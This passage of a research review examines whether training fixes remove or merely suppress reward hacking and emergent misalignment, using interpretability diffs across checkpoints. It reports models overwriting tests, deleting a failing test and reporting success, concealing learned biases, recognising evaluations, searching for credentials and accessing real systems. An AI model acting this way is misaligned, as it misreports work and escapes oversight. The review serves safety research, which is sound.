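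They ranked the latents by this difference, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the 1,000 that had risen most. A rise alone doesn't show that a latent causes misalignment, so they added each latent's direction to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength and checked for malicious answers. For the 40 latents with the strongest effects, they then searched for the largest strength that kept incoherent answers to at most 10 percent. This left ten latents that could steer the original model towards misalignment and the misaligned models away from it.

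The most effective latent was number 10, called the "toxic persona". In web text, it fires mostly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it fires on prompts that try to make the assistant play a character without rules. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study.

Unlike a crosscoder, a fixed dictionary keeps each latent's direction the same in every checkpoint. Latents therefore can't be misclassified as shared or exclusive, and researchers can measure a third checkpoint without retraining the dictionary. But the dictionary contains only concepts the base model already had. Wang and colleagues say that longer fine-tuning might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

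To correct the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code, they continued training it on either secure code or correct health advice, with four examples per step. After 35 steps, malicious answers had fallen to 0.1 percent with secure code (a single ambiguous answer) and 0.5 percent with health advice. Some measures of a broader set of misbehaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

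Wang and colleagues also measured the same latents after the repair, so their experiment is the closest published case to comparing an ancestor, a hacking checkpoint and a patched checkpoint. The latents most involved in the misalignment became less active after repair with either secure code or health advice. However, the model repaired with health advice still had a more active toxic persona latent than the original model, and it wrote insecure code more often than the model repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that correct examples from the original domain reverse the bad training more effectively, while examples from another domain mainly suppress its wider effects.

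This is weak evidence for suppression. The latent levels appear only in a graph, as averages over a small set of prompts. Nobody steered the repaired models to see whether the remaining activation still affected their answers, or searched them for latents that the repair had strengthened. The result is consistent with Dubiński and colleagues' finding that a coding cue still produced a few malicious answers after benign training, but no experiment has linked the cue to the remaining activation.

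The repair resembles a patch made with corrected examples, since secure code is the corrected version of the bad data. The fault was less like reward hacking, because the model learned it from written examples instead of a reward. The repair also nearly eliminated malicious behaviour that had spread to other topics, rather than an exploit.

Another of their experiments suggests why the repair was so quick. They added the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model predicted each training set. Its predictions improved on all the sets of incorrect advice and got worse on almost all the sets of correct advice. Training on correct advice should therefore weaken the latent, just as training on incorrect advice strengthens it. A reward-hacking latent would behave the same way only if corrected solutions are easier to predict without it. If the latent represents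 recognising that the tests can be edited, training on corrected solutions might do little to weaken it.

A latent can also stay raised for reasons other than an incomplete repair. In an experiment that mixed correct and incorrect examples in one training set, the toxic persona latent rose substantially with only 5 percent incorrect examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score did not rise until the share of incorrect examples reached somewhere between 25 and 75 percent. A developer who finds such a latent slightly raised in a well-behaved checkpoint therefore has reason for concern, but these results don't show how high the latent must rise before the behaviour is likely to return.

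### The reward-hacking models in the same study

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues examined two reward-hacking models. The first was GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 coding answers that modified or skipped unit tests or hard-coded the expected results. The second, from OpenAI's o3-mini family, learned to hack through reinforcement learning because its grader did not detect modified tests. By the end of training it hacked about 80 percent of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader almost never did.

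The o3-mini copies show the effect of using a corrected reward from the start, but not of correcting the reward after a model has learned to hack, because the strict copy never went through a hacking stage. Comparing the copies' activations could still give a useful reference for a patch, since the strict copy shows what the model is like after similar training without the exploit.

Both hacking models scored zero on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive. They more often claimed to have answers that required tools they lacked, and more often removed safety checks when this helped them meet a goal. In the GPT-4o version, the toxic persona latent was more active than in a non-hacking comparison model but less active than in the bad-advice models.

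A preliminary diff of the GPT-4o version found two other latents of interest. One fires on conversations in which one character lies to another, and adding its direction made the original model claim to have answers it could not have. The other fires on descriptions of crimes, and adding its direction made the model sabotage oversight more often. The prompts for this diff tested deception instead of coding, so the latents relate to the wider effects of learning to hack rather than to the exploit. A developer could measure these latents again after a patch, but would need to run the diff on coding transcripts to find a latent for overwriting tests.

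Wang and colleagues checked whether the ranking works without a test that brings out the behaviour, since a developer looking for an unknown exploit would not have one. They measured the latents on 100 examples from each fine-tuning set instead of on the evaluation questions. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and three important latents for sarcasm ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten important latents fell outside the top 1,000. This suggests that a developer could look for a reward hack by ranking latents on transcripts from the training run that taught it, but would still have to find out which of the top latents affect behaviour.

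### Features that the bad training had weakened

The original ranking included only latents whose activation rose. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up post from December 2025, uses the same SAE to examine the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. Several of the most important ones fire on explanations, advice or answers to questions, which the chat model normally gives.

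The latent that fell most, which the post calls the "assistant persona", is strongest at the marker that opens each assistant message. Adding its direction back to the misaligned models reduced malicious answers to below 1 percent in all of them, while incoherent answers stayed below 1 percent. The other latents that could re-align the models made their answers less coherent.

Subtracting many of these latents from the original GPT-4o did little to make it malicious, whereas the toxic persona latent could push a model toward or away from misalignment. OpenAI therefore interprets the toxic persona as driving misalignment and the assistant persona as protecting against it.

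If reward hacking works the same way, a patch could succeed by strengthening a protective latent and leaving the driver in place. Behaviour would improve whether the patch removed the driver or only suppressed it. A developer who measured only the hacking latent would see that it had survived, but not what was suppressing it. The steering result makes such suppression plausible, but the post doesn't report whether corrective training works this way. The steering experiment is also further from a real patch than the retraining experiment, because it restored the protective latent by adding a vector while the models ran, without changing their weights.

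A diff of the hacking and patched checkpoints would show a restored protective latent as new unless the developer also measured the ancestor.

### Blocking a feature and getting the behaviour back

A direct way to use such latents is to stop training from strengthening them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They selected a small set of latents that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the original model on bad advice again, with an added penalty. With $z_k$ for a latent's activation in the model being trained and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ for its activation in a frozen copy of the original, the penalty was the average over tokens of

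$$\sum_{k \in K^+} \max\left(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\right)^2 \;+\; \sum_{k \in K^-} \max\left(0,\; z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k\right)^2$$

The set $K^+$ contains latents that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. If a latent in $K^+$ has an activation of 0.5 in the frozen copy and 2.0 in the model being trained, it adds $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the penalty. If its activation in the model being trained is 0.3 instead, it adds nothing, because the penalty excludes changes in the harmless direction.

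At one strong setting, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93 percent, averaged over six kinds of bad training data. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models remained almost as good at the narrow task of giving bad advice. However, when Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training for much longer with the penalty still applied, the misalignment came back. They copied activations from one model into another to locate where in the network it returned, and found evidence that other latents or layers had taken over the role of the blocked ones.

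Unlike a switch between exploits, this kind of rerouting left the behaviour the same, but the mechanism behind it appears to have changed. A developer could meet the same problem after a patch if the hacking latent returned to its original level but the model kept overwriting tests through another part of the network. A behavioural test would catch this because the exploit would still be visible, but it would be harder to catch if the new mechanism acted only under an unusual cue.

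The experiment differs considerably from a patch, because the penalty prevented a fault instead of repairing one, and the training data rewarded the bad behaviour throughout. The nearest equivalent for a reward-hacking model would be an imperfect patch, in which a monitor penalises one internal sign of hacking while the reward still favours hacking.

### A model trained to hide what it had learned

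One published series of checkpoints comes from a replication of an Anthropic model organism built on Llama 3.3 70B, similar to the model on which Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining. In the first of three training stages, the model read synthetic documents describing biases in reward models. It then learned to exploit those biases through preference training, in which it saw pairs of answers and learned to favour one from each pair. Finally, adversarial training taught it to conceal the biases when questioned.

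An independent researcher analysed these checkpoints in a forum post. They had earlier compared 3,573 pairs of responses, each with one response that concealed the biases and one that confessed to them, and found 43 SAE features that were consistently more active on the concealing responses. In the follow-up, they tracked four of these features through the three stages. At each stage, they ran the model on the same responses without the prompts, and subtracted each feature's average activation on the confessions from its average on the concealing responses.

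| Feature | After reading about the biases | After learning to exploit them | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong concealment signal, absent from the original model | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| Deflecting with appreciation or validation | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| Deflecting with standard descriptions of itself | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| Feature that reverses between the original and trained models | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

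The two deflection features barely distinguished the two kinds of response until adversarial training. The strong concealment signal appeared as soon as the model read about the biases, fell by about 90 percent when the model learned to exploit them, and partly recovered later. The author concludes that exploit training did not teach concealment and that adversarial training may have added ways of deflecting questions without removing the underlying aim.

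The post followed only four features, so it doesn't show when the other 39 emerged. The response texts also seem to come from the final model. If the author chose the four features because they separated those responses in the final model, the features would tend to look strongest in that model even if concealment had developed gradually. The author lists other limits, including the use of a single model, the lack of causal tests, and averaging activations over a whole response before applying the SAE, which can blur features that fire on only a few tokens.

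The adversarial training rewarded the model for withholding information and did not try to stop it from exploiting the biases, so it was also not a patch. It is relevant to suppression in a narrower sense, because the model stopped disclosing a tendency it may have kept. Corrective training could have a similar effect if it relied on the model's own account of its work. A model that learned to describe its fake tests as genuine might acquire features like these, and a diff would show them as new in the patched checkpoint.

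### Directions followed while a model learned to hack

Wu and Tang's experiment is closer to real reward hacking because their models learned to overwrite tests through reinforcement learning. Besides the shortcut direction, they used sentence pairs in the same way to find directions for deception and awareness of being evaluated. They scored every attempt along all three directions throughout training.

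Only the shortcut score followed the hacking closely, and it stayed flat in copies trained without write access to the tests. The deception score rose modestly, and its values for hacking and honest attempts overlapped considerably. The evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly at all in Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers conclude that the models represented hacking mainly as taking an easy option and less as deliberate deception.

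That conclusion depends on the sentence pairs used. The deception pairs describe hiding one's true intentions from a system or an evaluator, and a model could write deceptive code without representing anything so explicit. Still, the result is a reason for developers to include a direction for shortcuts when checking a patch, and to be cautious about finding a low deception score reassuring.

Wu and Tang also found that after both models temporarily stopped hacking, limiting the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update made them start again sooner, and tighter limits had a larger effect. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini earned enough reward from correct solutions and never went back to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B still did. A patch that closes one exploit but leaves the tasks too hard to solve would probably create the same pressure to find another.

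Their remedy reduces the reward of attempts with high shortcut scores. Because it acts while the model is learning to hack, it produces a set of models that differ only in the treatment they received, rather than a corrected version of a model that already hacks. The table gives the share of test problems on which each model hacked when it could edit the tests, and the share it solved when it could not edit them.

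| Treatment during training | Phi-4-mini, hacked | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hacked | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from a language model acting as judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Reward scaled down by the shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No write access during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

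Phi-4-mini still hacked on about a quarter of the problems after training with the shortcut penalty. Comparing activations across the rows of the table could show whether the remaining hacks still have high shortcut scores or whether training selected hacks that score low. In the second case, the penalty would have led the model to hack in ways the detector misses.

An experiment would need to choose carefully which token to take the score from. Wu and Tang write that they used the last token of the prompt and compared scores across attempts at the same problem. Those attempts share one prompt, so their scores would be identical. They presumably mean the last token of each attempt.

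*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a similar penalty on a number puzzle called Countdown. The model is allowed to test its guesses but is told not to read a file that contains the target number. Deleting the attempts in which the model read the file did not reliably prevent hacking. Penalising attempts along an internal direction cut the rate of reading the file to at most 0.004, and the effect carried over to a chess environment.

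Models solved fewer puzzles honestly when the penalty used a direction from their own activations (48 to 60 percent) than when it used one from a frozen copy of the original model (71 percent). One possible reason is that a model's own direction changes during training, so the penalty ends up applying to something else. A diff of the two kinds of model could test this. Like Wu and Tang's remedy, the penalty took effect before the hacking was established, so the experiment is better evidence about preventing an exploit than about removing one.

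### Pairs that researchers have compared only by behaviour

Epifano, who trained the medical-advice model described earlier, also trained Qwen2.5-14B on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples. On 150 new tasks that could be gamed, a judge gave the resulting model an average hacking score of 63.5 out of 100, against 20.9 for the original. Epifano then trained other copies from the start on altered data. Deleting a quarter of the hacking examples changed the score by only 0.2 points. Replacing the same examples with honest answers to the same prompts lowered the score by 21.0 points and improved the quality of the answers.

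This reversed about half of the 42.6-point rise. Epifano's plan, written before the runs, required a drop of at least 21.3 points. The drop narrowly missed that threshold, so the result counts as unresolved. The 95 percent interval for the drop ran from 7.9 to 34.0 points.

The corrected model never passed through the fully hacking stage, so it is not a patched version of the hacking model. These models would still suit a first test of model diffing on reward hacking, because they include an ancestor, a strong hacker and a weaker hacker with known scores. They also include a natural null pair, because the model trained without the deleted examples hacks as much as the untreated one. If the method worked, researchers could use the weaker hacker to test whether honest examples lower a hacking latent's activation on every task or only on tasks like the corrected ones.

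The real repair in the same study was on the medical-advice model, and Epifano leaves open whether it removed the tendency to give malicious answers or only suppressed it. The way the model was built makes this unusually easy to examine. Its single-layer adapter has rank 1, which means that it can add only a single direction to the activations, by an amount that varies from token to token. If $h$ is the adapter's input, the damaged and repaired models add

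$$b\,(a \cdot h) \qquad \text{and} \qquad b'\,(a' \cdot h)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the adapter's two learned vectors before the repair and $a'$ and $b'$ are the same vectors afterwards. The input $h$ is identical in both models when they read the same text, so the comparison needs no dictionary. A developer could compute both additions on a wide range of prompts and look at where they differ.

Suppose the two directions are the same and equally long, and the amount falls from 4.0 to 0.2 on medical questions. If the amount fell by the same proportion on every prompt, that would suggest removal, at least in this layer. If it stayed at 3.5 on some other kind of prompt, the repair would have suppressed the bad advice only on some kinds of prompt. If $b'$ pointed in a different direction, the repair would have changed what the adapter does as well as when it acts. Epifano plans to release the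 adapters, so others could run this check. The check would not apply directly to a model corrected by reinforcement learning across all its layers, where the change is not so simple in form.

Hacking can also survive further training that is unrelated to it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) further trained reward-hacking versions of GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on synthetic documents meant to change what the models believe about their graders. The researchers then returned both models to the original environment to check that the extra training had not erased the hacking. Both still edited the test file instead of the solution.

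This differs from Epifano's medical model, where training on ordinary chat roughly halved the malicious answers. The two studies used different behaviours and amounts of training, so they don't establish that reward hacking is generally more durable. But the models that kept reward hacking after training on unrelated documents could serve as a control for corrective training. If a latent for test editing stayed equally strong after that unrelated training and then weakened after training on corrected examples, the developer could more confidently attribute the drop to the correction.

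*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose tendency to hack appeared only during reinforcement learning. The researchers asked OpenAI's o4-mini to solve number puzzles in which the test file was editable, and kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the tests. About 1.2 percent of these passed by cheating. Smaller models fine-tuned on all 15,599 solutions almost never hacked at first. Several learned to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B ended with a hacking rate of 96 percent. Without the fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to hack during reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero even with the fine-tuning.

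The filter kept the cheating solutions because it relied on the tests they exploited. A developer who uses the same unreliable tests to collect corrected solutions for corrective training could teach the model the exploit again.

For model diffing, the interesting point is after fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. A model that had seen the cheats and one trained on the same data without them would both behave honestly then, but the first would be much more likely to start hacking. Khalifa and colleagues studied only behaviour. If a crosscoder or an activation difference could tell the two models apart, that would be good evidence that these methods can detect a dormant tendency. A suppressed exploit in a patched checkpoint might be hidden in a similar way.

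The two models settled on different exploits. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the cheating examples, almost always rewrote the checking function. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. This suggests that earlier training can influence which exploit a model adopts, and so which one it might switch to after a patch. But the models also differ in size, so training may not be the whole explanation.

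*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contains the experiment that most resembles a real reward fix. The researchers contaminated a base model so that it tended to produce two kinds of text that a faulty checker would accept as correct, a universal string that worked on every prompt and a different string specific to each prompt. They then trained copies of the model with one of two patched checkers, one that blocked the universal string and one that blocked all the prompt-specific strings. Both patches removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers, so an audit of the checker would have rated them equally good.

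Blocking the universal string was the better of the two patches. When the model could learn about each prompt only separately, the results of the two patches differed by 6 points. When it could carry what it learned from one prompt to another, the gap grew by another 32 points at the larger of two learning rates. At the smaller rate it grew by only 2 points, and the interval for that increase included zero. The reward did not reveal the difference, since the patched checkers awarded at least 0.973 in every case.

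The weaker patch shows how rerouting can happen, because it left open an exploit that the model could learn on one prompt and use on all the others. An activation diff between the shared starting checkpoint and each patched model could show whether the patch had weakened this universal string or the prompt-specific ones. A crosscoder would probably find the universal string more easily, because a latent for it would fire on many prompts. Each prompt-specific string might appear too rarely to get a latent in the dictionary, so a patch that left those exploits in place could seem to have worked.

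## Comparisons of training snapshots in deployed models

Most of the experiments above used small models or short fine-tuning runs. Anthropic has also compared snapshots (saved versions) of its own full-size models and published some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview compare a model's internals before and after training. For each model, the researchers used a single sparse autoencoder rather than a crosscoder. They trained it on a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and used its latents, which Anthropic calls features, to make the comparison. OpenAI's cards and those for the later Claude models Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may contain further comparisons, but they have not been checked for this report.

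### What grew stronger in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believes was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. The researchers checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable across snapshots. They then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model on eight sets of text, ranking features by how much their average activation over tokens had changed.

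Four of the sets tempted the model to misbehave. They covered blackmail, research sabotage, financial crime and a collection of invented scenarios called synthetic honeypots. In a typical honeypot, the model plays a company's assistant and has a chance to delete files that incriminate it. Two other sets tested flattery and asked for the model's opinions. The last two, ordinary pre-training documents and generic chat questions, were controls.

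The feature that rose most on the honeypots fires on false statements and made-up terms, and the researchers labelled it "fake or suspicious content". It also ranked first on research sabotage, third on financial crime and fifth on blackmail. Features for machine-generated text, fictional content and discussions of AI safety reached the top ten on at least one of these sets. Anthropic interprets the pattern as growing evaluation awareness, meaning that the model increasingly represented the scenarios as artificial. The model's own remarks about being tested could explain some of the rise on the other three sets, where the researchers included its answers, but they can't explain the rise on the honeypots, where the researchers measured only the prompts.

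The rankings also included many irrelevant features. The ten features that rose most on the honeypots included one for colons in structured data and one for JavaScript code. On the generic chat questions, nearly all the large changes were in features for conversation formatting, and on the pre-training documents there was little change. A developer looking for a patch's effects can expect a similar mixture, probably with a smaller signal.

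The features that fell included one for mystical, often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreak prompts about misaligned AIs. These resemble the persona latents in OpenAI's work. No feature for deception or secrecy appeared among the notable changes. Anthropic warns that the experiments were "far from airtight". Like OpenAI's fixed dictionary, the SAE could lack concepts that the model acquired later.

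### Suppressing the features

To test whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed them by steering against their directions at every token. They did this for the four features above, six others related to fiction or simulation, and four directions computed from pairs of prompts, such as a prompt that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. The table gives the results for the final model.

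| Test | Answers that mentioned being tested, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering against ten random features at the same strength caused no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so the increase did not come just from disturbing the model. The highest rates came from the most effective of 14 directions, and most of the others gave 0 to 5 percent. Even the highest rate was below the roughly 11 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, without steering.

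The researchers repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot, which was slightly misaligned even without steering. Suppressing its evaluation awareness raised the rate of misaligned actions much more than in the final model, in some cases above Claude Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably accounts for some of the improvement during training, and that the model also improved in ways that did not depend on it.

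This design is useful for studying a patch. A patched model might leave the tests alone only when a coding task looks like an evaluation, and it would then pass every behavioural check that looked like one. If the developer suppressed evaluation awareness in both the hacking and patched checkpoints, any remaining difference in their hacking rates would be better evidence that the patch works outside evaluations. If the patched checkpoint then hacked as often as the other, the patch would have taught it mainly to recognise evaluations.

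The steering results have some weaknesses. The researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand to get large effects without making the text incoherent. Some directions may also combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, so suppressing them could reduce both. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without written deliberation, and Anthropic thinks steering may have damaged its reasoning.

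The four features also predicted ordinary behaviour poorly. The researchers took 1,000 answers from the earlier snapshot, ten for each honeypot. Among those that did not mention being tested, the features' activations predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. A feature can therefore become more active during training and affect behaviour under steering, yet explain little of the variation between answers.

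### Exaggerating the difference in outputs

The Sonnet 4.5 researchers also used logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models' next-token scores and lets the exaggerated model write answers. If $\ell_{\text{new}}$ and $\ell_{\text{old}}$ are the scores from the newer and older models, the amplified scores are

$$\ell_{\text{amp}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\left(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}\right)$$

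Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and the logit of the one that would begin a hack is 6 below the other's in the old model and 4 below it in the new one. The probability of the hack token is about 0.2 percent in the old model and 1.8 percent in the new one. With $\alpha = 1$, the gap shrinks to 2 and the probability rises to about 12 percent. A behaviour too rare to show up in a few hundred samples could become easy to observe.

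When the researchers amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model more frequently mentioned being tested, often earlier in its answer. It also became blunter, sometimes offering a "reality check" to users who had stated something false.

The effect of amplifying a patched model's changes depends on which older model it is compared with. Amplifying its changes from the hacking checkpoint would exaggerate the patch and probably make any remaining hacking rarer. Amplifying its changes from the ancestor would exaggerate whatever the original training taught and the patch failed to undo, along with the patch's other effects. Anthropic did not try either comparison on an exploit.

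### Before and after post-training in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners in April 2026, deals more directly with cheating. Earlier versions of the model took reckless actions during internal use, such as searching a computer's memory for login credentials they had not been given. Anthropic adjusted the training several times to address these behaviours, and reports that the final model is greatly improved but still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

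To find out whether post-training had caused such behaviour, the researchers collected transcripts in which post-trained models misbehaved and cut each one off just before the misaligned action. They had the pretrained model and the final model each continue the transcripts, and a grader checked whether the same behaviour appeared. Task cheating, which includes reward hacking, and overeagerness rose most from the pretrained model to the final one. Concealment and destructive actions fell modestly.

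The comparison is biased in both directions. The transcripts came from post-trained models that had already misbehaved, so the comparison is more likely to find the behaviour in the final model and misses anything that only the pretrained model would do. But Anthropic acknowledges that the text before the cut may contain subtle misbehaviour that the pretrained model simply continues, which would make the pretrained model look worse. Anthropic also notes that a pretrained model's natural behaviour in a long coding session is hard to define.

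The search for the internal cause was less successful. The researchers found that a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, and that the features whose activation had shifted most did not clearly have the strongest effects under steering. A developer would therefore need to measure a latent's effect in each checkpoint as well as its strength, as *Crosscoding Through Time* does.

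In some cases, a simple search of the training data worked better. The researchers searched for phrases and commands that appeared in the misbehaviour, and found examples that had reinforced closely related actions. Anthropic suggests that at least some of the change came from those specific examples and not from a general mechanism. A developer who has the training transcripts should probably search them for the exploit before training a crosscoder.

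A clearer result came from measuring directions for emotions and character traits in the pretrained and final models as they read the same transcripts. The emotion directions were about equally active in both models, but those for traits such as caution and perfectionism were more active in the final one. Steering an earlier version of the model along these trait directions made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. The two results are consistent, although they come from different versions of the model.

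### Features that can encourage or restrain

The Mythos Preview researchers also steered the model with features that fire during rule-breaking. In one transcript, the model searched for credentials after a user insisted that it complete a task. Subtracting a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced the searching because the model did the task by ordinary means and never considered the search. Adding the feature also reduced the searching, this time because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In other settings, moderate positive steering made misbehaviour more common, and stronger positive steering caused refusals.

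Anthropic suggests that such features represent both an action and the fact that it is wrong, so a little extra activation makes the action more salient, while a lot triggers refusal. The ten emotion directions closest to the unsafe-code feature were all negative and agitated, including "hateful" and "disgusted". This supports the explanation only weakly, because even the three closest had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the feature.

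If hacking latents behave this way, a developer who steers a patched checkpoint at a single strength could be misled. They might add the latent's direction, see no hacking, and conclude that the mechanism is gone when the model is in fact refusing. Testing a range of strengths and counting refusals separately from honest solutions would be better.

### Monitoring features during training

For Mythos Preview, the researchers also used SAE features to search for problems during post-training. They identified features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and unsafe behaviour, periodically sampled training transcripts, and flagged any transcript in which a feature's highest activation was above the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. Researchers then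 read the most concerning of the rest.

A flag alone is weak evidence. By design, each feature flags about 1 percent of transcripts like those in the calibration set, so 50 independent features would together flag about 40 percent. Anthropic gives a few examples of what the process found but does not report how often it missed problems. In one example, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the computer for files about how its task would be scored, which it eventually found.

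Another training transcript shows why a diff based on one dictionary can miss something important. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. An SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules fired during the deletion, but no feature for thinking about a grader did.

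An activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe activations in words, did find signs of a grader. Its descriptions referred to grading at roughly 10 percent of the tokens, although the model under study never mentioned grading in its output. Verbalisers can invent details, but Anthropic was inclined to trust a signal that appeared at so many tokens and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. The researchers did not test whether the hidden reasoning affected the model's actions. If a developer's dictionary had the same gap, a patch could leave thoughts about fooling the grader intact and the diff would not show them.

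Both cards describe large models in real training, which is an advantage over earlier experiments with planted behaviours. But post-training combines many kinds of task, so a difference between snapshots can't be attributed to one correction. Anthropic also reported the results for both models itself and selected the examples, and outside researchers can't repeat the measurements without access to the snapshots and the SAEs.

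### What pre-release auditing missed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic says that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

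Anthropic does not say whether that auditing included comparing the internals of different snapshots, so the incidents don't show whether such a comparison would have failed. It did use interpretability tools after the incidents. Mythos 5 had referred to the environment as simulated in 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these a natural-language autoencoder produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive by itself.

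Anthropic's auditing had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Comparing snapshots on the existing test prompts would therefore have been unlikely to activate whatever made Mythos 5 continue.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without a few training tasks designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. The version without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within normal variation between runs. Employees also found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake.

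A later experiment continued training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, using a broader set of these tasks. A grader scored how far each model argued its way past inconvenient evidence, from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 5.2 at the starting checkpoint, 4.1 in the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the version trained on the broader set. The three checkpoints are good candidates for model diffing because they share a training history and have measured differences in behaviour, but Anthropic reports only the behaviour.

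Another candidate is a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking. It attacked a simulated copy of the AI platform Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and the other released models tested never did. Comparing the two versions would show which internal changes accompany reward hacking in a full-size model. If Anthropic then trained the hacking version to stop, the same measurements could show how many of those changes the correction reversed.
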